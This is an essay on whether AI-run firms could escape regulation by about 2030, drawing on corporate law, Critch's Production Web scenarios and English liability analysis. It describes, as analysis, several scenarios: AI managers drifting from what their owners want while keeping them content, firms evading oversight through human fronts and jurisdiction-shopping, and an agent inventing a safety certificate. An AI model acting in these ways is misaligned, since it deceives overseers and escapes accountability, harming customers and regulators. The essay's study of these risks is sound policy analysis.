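# Could AI-run firms outpace regulation? The case for and against

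## What an automated firm is and how regulation reaches a firm

An automated firm is a business in which AI makes the day-to-day decisions, including management decisions, whoever owns it. Such a firm might choose its suppliers, set its prices, answer its customers and pay its bills with few or no people involved. Lawyers, economists and AI researchers disagree on whether regulators could keep control of these firms if many appeared by about 2030.

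In an automated firm, AI agents make the decisions. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as sending email, writing code or paying bills. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe the aim as a system that can take a very general instruction, such as turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, and then make and carry out a plan on its own. In an earlier draft, they noted that economists had largely studied AI as a tool that firms add to production. But developers have a larger role in mind for it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divides AI development into five stages, with agents that can act for a user over several days at stage three and AI that can function as a whole organisation at stage five.

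### What a company is in law

A company is a legal entity separate from the people who own it. Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, find the same basic form in virtually every important economy. It combines legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management under a board, and ownership by investors.

Legal personality means that a company can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Its property is separate from its owners' property. The company's creditors have first claim on it, ahead of any owner's personal creditors, and in a standard corporation no owner can withdraw a share of it at will. The law also settles who can sign for the company, and it lets outsiders sue the company without naming each owner, as they had to do with Anglo-American partnerships until the late nineteenth century. This gives regulators,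 too, a defendant even when the owners are scattered or hard to find.

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose what they put in but do not owe its debts themselves. Delaware, the US state that many large companies choose as their legal home, applies this rule to limited liability companies (LLCs), a flexible form that small businesses often use. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 18-303. Liability to third parties* (2023), neither an owner nor a manager owes an LLC's debts "solely" because of that role, so an owner who personally commits fraud is still liable for it. The protection also covers LLC debts that arise from torts, meaning wrongful harm to other people.

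Armour and colleagues see compelling reasons for limited liability towards lenders and suppliers, who can adjust their terms to the risk. They find that these reasons generally do not apply to a stranger injured by the company's negligence, because the stranger had no chance to bargain. Much regulation exists to protect people in that position.

A company can act only through others, such as the managers who run the business from day to day and can commit it to contracts. In a standard corporation, managers work under a board of directors elected by the shareholders. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires every director to be a natural person (a human being), so an AI agent cannot sit on the board of a Delaware corporation. But a board can have just one director, and the business need only run "under the direction of" the board. A lone director could therefore serve as a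 human front, leaving every decision to an agent and merely signing the papers, at some risk of breaching the duty of care that directors owe.

Some kinds of company, including the American LLC, can operate without a board. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument that software could direct an LLC under existing statutes, because the LLC's internal agreement can give legal effect to the states of an algorithm. But no AI system has legal personality. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes the present approach as tracing whatever an AI system does to a legal person, and ultimately to a human. If an AI agent orders a thousand phone chargers, the legal buyer is the company or person behind the agent.

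### Degrees of automation

Automation comes in degrees, and the legal problems change with them. Take an online shop that sells phone accessories.

| Degree | What AI does in the shop | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Drafts product descriptions and suggests prices at someone's request | Run the shop and make every decision |
| AI as staff | Answers customers, reorders stock, places adverts, keeps the books | Manage the shop and check the work |
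| AI as manager, with human approval | Decides what to sell, at what price and from which supplier | Approve large decisions, such as a loan or a new line of goods |
| AI as manager, with a passive owner | Makes the large decisions too | Put in money and collect the profit |
| No human owner | Makes all decisions and controls the money | Nobody owns or controls the shop |

The shop becomes an automated firm once AI takes over as manager, even if a person still approves the large decisions. Human approval can gradually become passive ownership without anyone outside noticing, because an owner who approves every request without reading it leaves the same paperwork as one who studies each request.

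*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives an example of passive ownership in which a founder uses a team of AI agents instead of human staff, gives them initial instructions, and then does not oversee them. Whether the founder is liable for what the agents do depends partly on the facts and partly on unsettled law, because the agents are not legal persons and it is hard to hold the founder vicariously liable, meaning liable for someone else's acts.

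The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would give this arrangement its own legal form, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AIC would have a single owner, either an individual or another Delaware entity, and the bill defines its "manager" as an AI agent. The news site Spotlight Delaware expects the bill to reach the state legislature in 2027.

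Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, illustrates a business with no human owner using an automated newsletter. Software collects articles from the web, emails them to subscribers and handles the payments. If the record of who owned it disappeared, the software would keep running. Fagan says a business could end up ownerless by accident, by design (to avoid tax, for instance) or because agents create further agents that nobody asked for. Nonprofit corporations are already ownerless in the legal sense that no one holds both the right to control them and the right to their profits, but they still have people in charge. An automated firm is ownerless in a stronger sense when no identifiable person owns or controls it.

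Most real cases in 2026 fall in the middle of the table, where agents do the work of staff or manage under a person who approves the large decisions. Fagan observes that no corporation today eliminates managerial discretion, because nobody can foresee every change in circumstances and write instructions for it. This reasoning applies more strongly to software that follows fixed rules than to agents that can revise their own plans. Trials of AI-run businesses have begun to measure how well such agents cope with unforeseen changes.

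### How regulation reaches a firm

Lessig (2006), in *Code v2*, defines "regulability" as a government's capacity to regulate behaviour within its proper reach. To regulate well, he argues, a government needs to know who someone is, where they are and what they are doing. The early internet offered no simple way to establish any of these. Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, divide a regulator's enforcement work into detecting bad behaviour, developing a response, enforcing it, assessing the result and modifying the approach. Following a single case from beginning to end helps show where an automated firm might escape. Suppose the online shop sells chargers that overheat and start fires. The regulator then has five things to do.

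1. Know that the firm exists. Company registers do much of this work. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 101. Incorporators; how corporation formed; purposes*, founders form a corporation by filing a certificate with the state. The filing reveals the company, though not necessarily the fact that an AI agent runs it. A shop that trades without forming a company may leave no such filing at all.

2. See what the firm does. Investigators have to connect the fires with the shop, and then find out whether it kept reordering the chargers after customers complained. An agent may leave a complete record of its messages and payments, which would make the job easier than with human staff. Its reasons are harder to recover: Hadfield and Koh note that machine learning routinely makes an agent's goals and behaviour opaque.

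3. Attribute the firm's acts to someone who can answer for them. The candidates include the company, its owner, its director and the developer of the agent. As Hadfield and Koh point out, few legal systems hold people liable for acts that they could neither foresee nor control. The more general the owner's instructions, the more room there is for that defence.

4. Impose a sanction that hurts. An AI system does not have a human body or human feelings on which punishment could work, so the sanction has to fall on the company's assets or on a person. A company with too few assets to pay what a court could order is judgment-proof, and a larger fine makes no difference to it.

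5. Do all this before the harm is done. Closing the shop after it has sold its last charger protects none of its customers. Timing also matters for whole kinds of business. Regulatory lag is the time between a new kind of business starting to operate and a regulator acting on it effectively.

A firm is unregulable if regulators fail at one or more of these steps: identifying it, observing it, holding someone liable for it, or stopping it in time to matter and at a bearable cost. The remedy depends on which step fails. A regulator who cannot find the shop's owner may still be able to persuade its hosting company to take the site offline. That would stop the sales but would not compensate anyone whose house had burned down.

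An unregulable firm is different from an unregulated one, to which no rule yet applies. A legislature can change that by passing a rule. An unregulable firm is also different from one that takes a lot of work to regulate, though regulation can fail when that work is multiplied across many firms. Suppose an investigator needs two weeks to trace one anonymous shop. That is manageable for a single shop, but tracing 100,000 shops would take nearly 4,000 years of one investigator's time, and investigators would never reach most of them.

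Whether a firm is unregulable can also change over time. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, an essay from the early years of the web, Lessig disputed the view that the internet was unregulable by nature. He argued that it was hard to regulate because its design concealed who was sending what, and that businesses and governments could change the design by adding ways to identify users. Automated firms may also be hard to regulate only because of how they are designed, so a claim that they are unregulable needs to specify a period. The claim at issue here concerns the near term, meaning by about 2030.

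### Three positions

One position is that automated firms will outpace regulators. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells the story of a "production web" of companies that gradually automate their management because companies that hold back lose business to competitors that automate. The companies come to trade mainly with one another, in digital currencies that are hard to audit, until governments can no longer shut them down. The story has no date and ends in human extinction. The much narrower near-term claim is that by about 2030 there will be many automated firms for which regulators fail at one or more of the five steps, and that competition will keep adding to their number.

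A second position is that existing law is enough, because some person or company stands behind every automated firm and courts can already reach them. Part of Fagan's argument supports this view. He argues that where an AI system can be traced to its originator, ordinary property law can assign it an owner and keep that owner accountable. For untraceable systems, he proposes extra measures, including bounties for whoever captures them. If this position is right, regulators will deal with most automated firms by pursuing the people and companies around them, and the few firms that escape enforcement will look much like today's shell companies and frauds.

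Others hold that automated firms need a legal form of their own. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue for Delaware's draft bill. Both have a stake in it, as Nay heads Norm Ai, the company leading the private side of the project, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They expect a recognised form to make an AI agent's conduct visible and to give people a definite entity to bring claims against. They predict that without such a form in the United States, the same businesses will operate offshore and on anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach.

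## The case that automated firms will outrun regulators

The argument that automated firms will outrun regulators rests mainly on competition. Companies that automate their management take business from those that don't, and governments that restrict automated firms lose them to governments that welcome them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch made this argument in the most detail in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He told four versions of a story about the "production web", which differ in who automates first and how governments lose control.

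### The Production Web

Version 1a begins with software that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff, and even settle some disputes between colleagues, without them. The most automated companies close deals faster and handle more of them at once, so they increasingly trade with one another, at first in materials, property, construction and utilities. Within a few years most of them have replaced all their human workers.

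These companies switch to purely digital currencies because waiting for a bank with human staff wastes time. Regulators then lose track of them, because without payments in ordinary money there is no paper trail and an audit reveals little. Courts cannot do much either, because competition law relies on a "consumer welfare standard", under which the main test is whether customers are worse off, and these companies sell a great many goods very cheaply.

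Version 1c omits the switch to digital currencies. Some banks also automate, and the companies bank with them. Governments demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend, how the spending serves their business goals and how those goals benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either loosen their rules too or fall behind. When people later ask their governments to shut the companies down, officials find that they cannot do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

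| Version | What automates first | How regulators fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Companies leave the banks and the paper trail ends |
| 1b | Software engineering | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management, then some banks | Countries loosen their rules to attract the companies |
| 1d | Dealmaking, through DAOs | The change takes months and seems to benefit everyone, so governments hesitate |

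A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that holds money and takes votes through programs on a blockchain. In version 1d, AI software does the bargaining for the DAOs. Five DAOs exist after 30 days and dozens after 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. The DAOs give homeowners free cars and sometimes yachts to discourage them from backing regulation. Critch expects governments to act more slowly here than in a pandemic, because nobody appears to be suffering.

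The remedy differs between 1a and 1c. In 1a, regulators cannot see what the firms do, so better payment records would help. In 1c, more reporting would change little because regulators already receive the reports. They cannot stop the firms without causing unacceptable harm, because too many people depend on them for income.

### Why stopping one firm may not be enough

Critch calls the pattern behind these stories a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. Persuading one person to skip the meal can be harder than persuading the whole group to go somewhere else.

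In the Production Web scenario, competitive pressure keeps automation going. Managers may lose their jobs before or after engineers, and banks may automate or lose their customers to automated competitors, but faster producers win either way. A regulator who closes one automated firm therefore leaves a gap in the market for the next one. Critch concludes that governments would have to reduce the competitive pressure itself or get companies to cooperate more. In *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, Critch (2023) makes a related criticism of research on the subject, because most of it has looked at the failure of a single advanced system.

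The Production Web idea explains why enforcement against individual firms could succeed every time and still fail overall. It is much weaker on timing. Critch writes that it does not matter how or when governments and banks fall behind, "only that they fall behind eventually", but a claim about 2030 depends on when. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he later gave an 80% chance that AI able to do all human work would arrive before the end of 2029, but he placed most of the risk of people gradually ceding control of industry to it between 2030 and 2040. His forecast therefore puts the Production Web largely in the 2030s, after the near term.

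The stories also assume that companies adopt whatever is most efficient. One reader who admired the 2021 essay found this unconvincing, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automation. Critch acknowledges research finding that companies have sometimes competed to raise safety standards, and he endorses a proposal to have providers of regulation compete so that oversight keeps up with technology.

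Critch credits an earlier version of the idea to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who described an "ascended economy" in *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016). In his example, a battery maker replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business-running software. Eventually, even its owner is an investment fund run by an algorithm. Each step makes financial sense. Alexander thought such companies would be "near-impossible to regulate" because he expected them to use cryptocurrency and to run in the cloud, across national borders.

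Alexander imagined a ride-hailing app that takes payment in Bitcoin and offers a small cut of its income to anyone who lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but in Alexander's view it could destroy the business only by arresting every driver and passenger. This probably overstates the difficulty. Drivers work on public streets, so a city could fine enough of them to leave the app with very few cars, even if its code kept running.

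Alexander himself did not think the future would look like this, because he expected far more powerful AI to arrive before an economy could form around automated companies. He also argued that, barring accidents, nearly every chain of companies ends in human customers and investors. If so, regulators will usually be able to pressure someone, even when a firm in the chain has no staff.

### One founder, 100,000 businesses

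In 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether almost all companies will eventually have AI founders and AI managers, and examined the reasons people give for answering no.

Byrnes argues that even if AI only matches good human executives, as some people expect, millions of copies could end up competing in every line of business. Competent founders are scarce, but the owner of equally competent software could run as many copies as the available chips allow, and then pay for more chips.

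Byrnes argues that a single entrepreneur who lets AI run businesses could swamp the many who use it only for advice. Others expect entrepreneurs to stay in charge, and Byrnes likes that idea and thinks many people would choose it, but he says someone will ask why they should create one great business when they could create 100,000 at once. He imagines a conglomerate called "Everything, Inc.", whose AI agents look for opportunities, found and staff tens of thousands of ventures, and spend the profits on more agents. One venture makes solar cells in the desert, another runs biology experiments, and a third is getting permits for a petrol station in New Jersey.

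The example is better evidence of rapid growth than of escape from the law. All these ventures legally belong to one organization with one very rich owner, so a regulator would know whom to sue and the defendant could pay. Regulators would have a harder time with 100,000 separate companies registered under different names and with almost no money.

A third group expects governments to ban AI-run companies. Byrnes supposes that every country passes such a ban and enforces it exactly as written. A company could still use a human as a front, or the people behind it could avoid forming a company at all. In *A brief history of the automated corporation*, a fictional history written as if from 2041, the law still requires human directors almost everywhere, but without any deliberate evasion, the directors come to rely on AI for much or all of their work.

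A firm can get around a rule about who holds a title by appointing a human front. The front may not protect the firm from the rest of the law, because a court can question and punish that person, as lawyers who think existing law is enough emphasize. A ban would require proof of who really made each decision, and that proof would be hard to get.

Byrnes says little about timing. He believes the best humans will always be better at founding and running companies than large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, so he has a more powerful kind in mind. One of his readers disagreed, arguing that present models could already compete with a whole management hierarchy. The reader reasoned that human hierarchies make poor decisions partly because managers have different interests, and that a single AI system could avoid this problem even if its individual decisions were worse than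 a top executive's.

Another reader objected that nobody will automate a task if the AI costs more than the worker, even if the technology works. Byrnes answered that this treats a company as a fixed list of tasks, when a great founder's value lies in working out what to do next. His answer is persuasive for the founder of Amazon, but less so for an online shop selling phone accessories, where most of the work is routine and automation probably depends on cost. Byrnes also answers no to his own question. He expects either a permanent worldwide ban on more capable AI or, more probably, a takeover by AI that would have no use for companies.

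### Competition between jurisdictions

Critch's version 1c depends on countries loosening their rules to attract automated firms. LoPucki (2018) had already argued in *Algorithmic Entities* that company law works this way, making it "virtually impossible for any government to regulate algorithmic control of entities".

Founders can incorporate a company anywhere, regardless of where it will operate. The company can then do business almost everywhere else, while still governed by the company law of the place where it was incorporated. Governments together earn billions of dollars a year from selling incorporations, and LoPucki expects buyers to prefer whichever government restricts them least.

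A company can also change its legal home without moving an office or a machine. LoPucki lists four ways to do so:

- It can form a second company elsewhere, transfer its assets to it and dissolve itself.
- It can merge into a company elsewhere.
- It can convert into a company of the new jurisdiction, in some cases just by filing a form.
- A company from outside the United States can become a Delaware or Nevada company while continuing to exist under its original law, which gives it a quick exit if its first home turns hostile.

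LoPucki disagrees with Bayern's remark that legislatures could easily amend their LLC laws to stop software from directing an LLC. He thinks a state that did so would lose business to other governments, because founders would buy the same kind of company there. Some places, such as California, apply parts of their own company law to companies formed elsewhere that mainly operate there. LoPucki expects this to help little, since those rules concern shareholder meetings and the election of directors. If an algorithm controlled the company, any directors and shareholders would be nominees following the algorithm's instructions.

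LoPucki concedes that a government can seize whatever assets a company keeps on its territory and set conditions for doing business there. If the shop with the overheating chargers moved its registration from Delaware to the Seychelles, a safety regulator could still seize the chargers in a local warehouse. But the place of incorporation determines, among other things, whose names the company must disclose, who may control it, and often whether an injured customer can claim against the owner. Rivalry between jurisdictions is therefore most damaging when a regulator is trying to find out who is behind a firm and hold that person liable. Even there, governments sometimes act against their commercial interest. LoPucki notes that European Union countries had begun to require companies to disclose their real owners, though a founder who objects can incorporate elsewhere.

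Delaware now offers a test of the argument. In July 2025 its governor signed a resolution to prepare a regulatory sandbox for AI, a time-limited scheme in which approved firms test something new under supervision, with some rules lifted. A state senator said in the State of Delaware's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* that testing AI agents in corporate governance would put Delaware "ahead of other states". The draft bill for AI-managed companies (AICs) followed in 2026. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a centre for corporate governance at the University of Delaware, told WHYY in *‘Not putting brakes on’* that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this". The investor Mark Cuban, quoted in TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, said "First to market makes a killing" and urged any governor who wanted more revenue to let people incorporate with an AI agent.

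Delaware has a lot to protect. In 2022, it was the legal home of 68% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, according to the law firm Fasken's commentary *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026).

Officials and investors do talk as LoPucki would predict, but the bill itself fits the theory less well. As Fasken describes it, a committee of state officials would decide which AICs to admit, and each AIC would need a minimum amount of capital and would have to tell business partners that they were dealing with an autonomous entity. A pure race to the bottom would not produce those conditions, so Delaware seems to be offering legal certainty as well as leniency.

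American states also face limits on how far they can compete. In October 2026 James Comer, who chairs the oversight committee of the US House of Representatives, asked Delaware's governor for documents on the plan. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports his concern that the plan could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. TechRadar reports that he also warned of possible federal legislation. Delaware's legislature has not yet considered the bill, so no state has relaxed its law because of this rivalry.

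The argument is stronger internationally, because no legislature sits above countries. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, draws on a European Commission adviser's observation that large corporations cross borders easily while enforcement is split among many small, poorly funded agencies. Veitch also argues that autonomous AI is moving beyond the law altogether. Courts decide whether the acts of legal persons are legal or illegal, and an AI system is not a legal person, so in his view courts cannot apply that distinction to what it does. This reasoning fits most automated firms badly, because the company is a legal person even if the agent running it is not, though it fits software with no company and no owner much better.

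### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case for the near-term claim has five premises.

1. **Ability.** By about 2030, AI agents can run ordinary businesses at a profit with little human help. This is empirical, and trials of AI-run businesses already bear on it.
2. **Competitive pressure.** Firms that automate their management take business from firms that do not. This too is empirical, and the answer probably differs between industries.
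3. **Cheap multiplication.** Anyone who can run one such business can start thousands more at little extra cost. This is an empirical matter of registration fees and bank accounts as well as computing.
4. **Slow states.** Automated firms spread faster than regulators learn to deal with them. The evidence here is historical, from the time regulators took to catch up with earlier kinds of business.
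5. **Rivalry between jurisdictions.** Governments loosen their rules, or hesitate to tighten them, for fear of losing business. This is partly empirical. Officials plainly feel the incentive, but nobody yet knows whether it will weaken the rules that matter most.

Ability, pressure and multiplication would together produce many automated firms, but they would not be enough to make those firms unregulable. That would also require slow states or rivalry, and regulators that keep pursuing firms one at a time with human staff, an assumption the argument's supporters seldom state. In the future imagined in *A brief history of the automated corporation*, most regulators adopt new technology much more slowly than firms do, partly because people resist handing lawmaking to machines and partly because the firms lobby hard. But Estonia builds automated regulators, and competition authorities break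 up giant companies more readily because doing so now sacrifices less efficiency. If regulators can automate as cheaply as firms can, the number of firms alone will not overwhelm them.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged the Production Web soon after Critch published it. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what the people it works for want. Christiano asked why a company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would ever stop serving them. Such a company might automate completely and produce as efficiently as any rival, yet it would still hand the proceeds to its owners. He also asked why an AI chief executive that could see competition leading to a terrible outcome would not warn the board.

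Critch replied that by then the board would have given up those conversations. In his scenario, the AI at first checks in regularly and the directors correct its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without consulting the directors. Even if the AI warns that its decisions will drift from what they want, they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none can reach an agreement with its rivals. Critch points to competition law as one obstacle, presumably because it restricts agreements between competitors.

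Christiano was not persuaded. He said that a system that keeps its owners content from day to day while moving ever further from what they want is a standard example of misaligned AI. He also doubted that pressure from rivals would be strong enough. He estimated that if an owner reinvested 95% of income while the average was 99%, the economy could grow 10,000-fold before the owner's share fell by about half. Critch thought that small advantages would add up, but that each would be too small to prompt regulators to step in.

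Another participant argued that governments would have both the motive and the means to force a slowdown if honest AI advisers warned them of the danger. The United States and China regulate companies for reasons far less serious than human extinction, he pointed out, and a handful of powers control most of the world's AI industry. This is a good reply to the extinction scenario, but it is less help with a flood of small firms that sell dangerous chargers or cheat their customers, because no great power will treat those firms as a threat to its survival.

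The exchange leaves most of the regulatory question open, because Christiano and Critch were arguing about whether AI would serve its owners. Regulation often exists because serving the owner harms someone else. An agent perfectly aligned with the owner of the phone accessories shop might keep selling the faulty chargers as long as the profit exceeded the expected fine. If Christiano is right, it would help regulators, because the owner can ask the agent what it did and why, and a court can order the owner to pass on the answer. If Critch is right, the owner may have stopped asking, and perhaps nobody at the company can explain its decisions.

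Critch's story also suggests a fairly ordinary remedy. His directors abandon their check-ins only because their rivals do. A law requiring every company in a market to keep them would remove the disadvantage of doing so alone, provided that inspectors could tell real reviews from mere sign-offs and that firms under looser foreign rules could not sell into the same market.

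## The case that existing law is enough

Critch's production web and Byrnes's "Everything, Inc." both consist of companies, and courts and regulators have long experience controlling companies. People who think existing law is enough argue that replacing a company's managers with software changes less than it seems, because the company still exists and someone still owns it, takes its profit or set up its software.

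### Companies are already hard to see into

No single person fully understands a large company. A bank's chief executive cannot say why a branch refused a particular loan, and the clerk who refused it may not know the reasons for the bank's lending policy. Regulators therefore concentrate on results. They limit what a company may do to other people, require it to keep accounts and test its products, and make it pay for harm it causes. A safety inspector can test a heater without knowing who decided to sell it, so the test is the same if an AI agent made the decision.

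Some companies already leave much of their management to software. Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, gives the example of DoorDash, a delivery company with 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are contractors. On such platforms, algorithms rather than human managers hire, assess, pay and dismiss the drivers. Davis notes that the drivers lack protections such as the minimum wage, because American employment law does not extend them to contractors. That is a gap in the rules, but DoorDash has never been hard to find or to take to court.

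The comparison is weaker for gathering evidence. Regulators learn a great deal from people inside companies, including whistleblowers and managers who testify to avoid prison. An automated firm may have no such people, so investigators would depend on its records, which help only if the firm keeps them and hands them over.

### Software cannot be a defendant

An AI system has no legal personality, so a court can hold only a person or company liable for what it did. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, is the most thorough recent account of how an English court would decide who is liable. The taskforce is a panel of lawyers and academics led by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the judge who heads civil justice in England and Wales.

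The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) concluded that English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a new liability regime. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the law divides responsibility among the people and companies that develop, deploy and use a system. If there is a contract between them, it will usually settle who bears a loss. Otherwise, the main basis for a claim is negligence, the part of the law that deals with carelessness.

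The statement does not bind any court, though Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements. It covers only private claims for unintended harm, and CMS's *UKJT consultation* lists criminal, competition, tax and regulatory law among the subjects outside the draft. The statement therefore supports the view that victims can claim compensation, but not the view that a regulator could find an automated firm or close it.

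### Who pays for a dangerous heater

Suppose an AI agent manages the online shop from the earlier examples. The shop belongs to a company with one shareholder, who takes the profit and asks no questions, and one director, who signs whatever the agent prepares. The agent starts selling a cheap electric heater. One of the heaters overheats, burns down a customer's flat and injures her.

Her contract is with the company, which is the seller no matter who or what chose the stock. Agency law normally makes a company responsible for people it authorises to act for it, but an AI agent is not legally an agent. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, cites the law professor Deborah DeMott, who argues that an AI system lacks the capacity to be one. Courts treat the AI as a tool and hold the company responsible for how it used it. Suppose the shop's chatbot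 had told the customer that she could safely leave the heater on overnight. On the taskforce's reasoning, as A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains it, a court would probably treat those words as the company's own if the shop had presented the chatbot as speaking with its authority.

Treating AI as a tool may make companies harder to sue. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. English law has no equivalent rule for an AI system itself, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). If a company replaces a careless buyer with a careless program, the customer therefore has to show that the company itself was at fault. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) argues that American courts could plausibly extend the employer's rule to AI agents.

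If a defective heater injured her, she may not need to prove fault. American product liability law makes commercial sellers pay for injuries that a defective product causes in foreseeable use, however careful they were. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 places similar liability on manufacturers and importers, so it covers the shop if the shop imported the heater. Neither rule depends on what information the agent had or why it chose that supplier.

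A customer may need to rely on negligence when these rules do not apply, or when she wants to sue someone other than the seller. She has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a foreseeable loss. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's main conclusion on autonomous AI, which is that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what such a system does, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". A company that tells an agent to find electrical goods with high profit margins can foresee that it might buy unsafe ones. The taskforce also expects courts to ask how much supervision there should have been, so never checking the agent is more likely to count against the company than to excuse it.

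Proving the cause could be difficult. The customer has to show that the fire would not have happened if the company had taken proper care, and perhaps nobody can reconstruct why the agent picked that heater. A&O Shearman describe several ways around this in the taskforce's analysis:

- A court can draw inferences against a company that failed to keep the relevant records.
- Experts can run simulations. They might give the agent the same list of suppliers with stricter instructions and see whether it still orders the heater.
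- If proof is impossible in principle, a court might accept that the company materially increased the risk. English judges have so far done this only in personal injury cases.

She is unlikely to succeed against the developer of the AI model underneath the agent. A general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer can seldom foresee a particular one. The taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, who is not usually liable for a stabbing. A&O Shearman doubt the comparison is as strong as the taskforce suggests, because misuse of an AI model can do far more widespread damage. They also describe businesses between the model developer and the public as a "squeezed middle", which may owe customers compensation that it cannot recover from its suppliers. The automated shop is in that position, and it may have very little money.

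The director is another possible defendant. He has probably breached his duty of care by signing orders without reading them. He owes that duty to the company rather than to the customer, so it helps her only indirectly. If her claim bankrupts the company, a liquidator can sue the director and share the proceeds among the creditors. She can sue him herself if he took part in the wrong, for instance by approving another order after hearing about the fire.

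Finally, she can ask the court to disregard the company and make the shareholder pay. Courts do this when an owner has abused the company, for example by using it to commit fraud or treating its bank account as their own. They do it rarely, particularly in England, and usually not just because the company was given very little money to start with.

The shareholder's ignorance offers some protection against a claim for deceit. Suppose the agent invented a safety certificate for the heater. As Freshfields explain, the taskforce thinks deceit requires a developer or user who intended the false statement, or was reckless about whether it was true, and who meant someone to believe it. A passive owner may have intended none of this. The customer could still claim for negligence, but rules that depend on a guilty mind fit poorly with a business in which no human made the decision.

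### What courts have decided so far

Few cases on liability for AI have reached the English courts, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). Two well-known North American cases concern ordinary companies that handed a task to AI. Better Markets describes the first, in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist. The airline argued that the chatbot, not the company, was legally responsible for the mistake. A tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay.

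In the other case, families sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it wrongly denied care to elderly patients by relying on an AI model it knew had a 90% error rate. The court let the case go ahead and ordered UnitedHealth to give the families' lawyers access to the algorithm. Better Markets takes both cases as a sign that companies cannot escape responsibility by blaming an algorithm. It expects courts to go further after a major disaster and hold companies to something close to strict liability for what their agents do.

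Both defendants were large, solvent and easy to find. The cases show that a court will attribute an AI system's acts to the company using it, but a case against an anonymous shop with no money would test a different part of the law.

Private claims have one advantage over inspections when there are many firms. If 100,000 automated shops each injure someone, 100,000 people have a reason to sue, and they do not have to wait for an inspector. This works when someone's flat has burned down, but it works badly when a customer has lost £15 or does not know that AI caused the loss. The families in the UnitedHealth case alleged that the insurer counted on patients not appealing, because many lacked the knowledge, money or health to do so.

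### The human front

A company can evade a ban on AI managers by appointing a human front, as Byrnes points out. But anyone who signs papers for a business they do not run takes a serious legal risk. In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered a director who knew almost nothing about her family's reinsurance brokerage while her sons took millions from it. The court held that her inattention was negligent, and her estate owed more than $10 million. A director who leaves everything to an AI agent would have trouble arguing that their own inattention was more acceptable.

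The law can also reach the person behind the front. Under English company law, someone whose instructions the directors usually follow is a "shadow director" and owes directors' duties. This definition covers a hidden owner who tells the front what to sign, but it might not cover one who started the agent, gave it no further instructions and let it instruct the front. A court would then have to decide whether the agent's instructions were really the owner's.

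In practice, the customer's difficulty is that the person named on the company's papers is not the one with the money. This front may be a student with no savings who is paid a small monthly fee to sign. The real beneficiary may be rich and appear in no public record, since, as Davis notes, it is easy to create an anonymous business entity in the United States.

Investigators can start with the front, who may know who recruited them and where the fee comes from. The threat of prison also works on people who have no money. If the agent recruited the front by email and pays from an account in another company's name, questioning the front may not identify the beneficiary, and investigators would have to trace the money through banks. The law therefore works well against human fronts when the front can identify the beneficiary and one of them can pay. Otherwise the customer may win her case but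 receive no money.

### Whether there is time to adapt

Courts develop these rules one case at a time, which works best if automated firms spread slowly. The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

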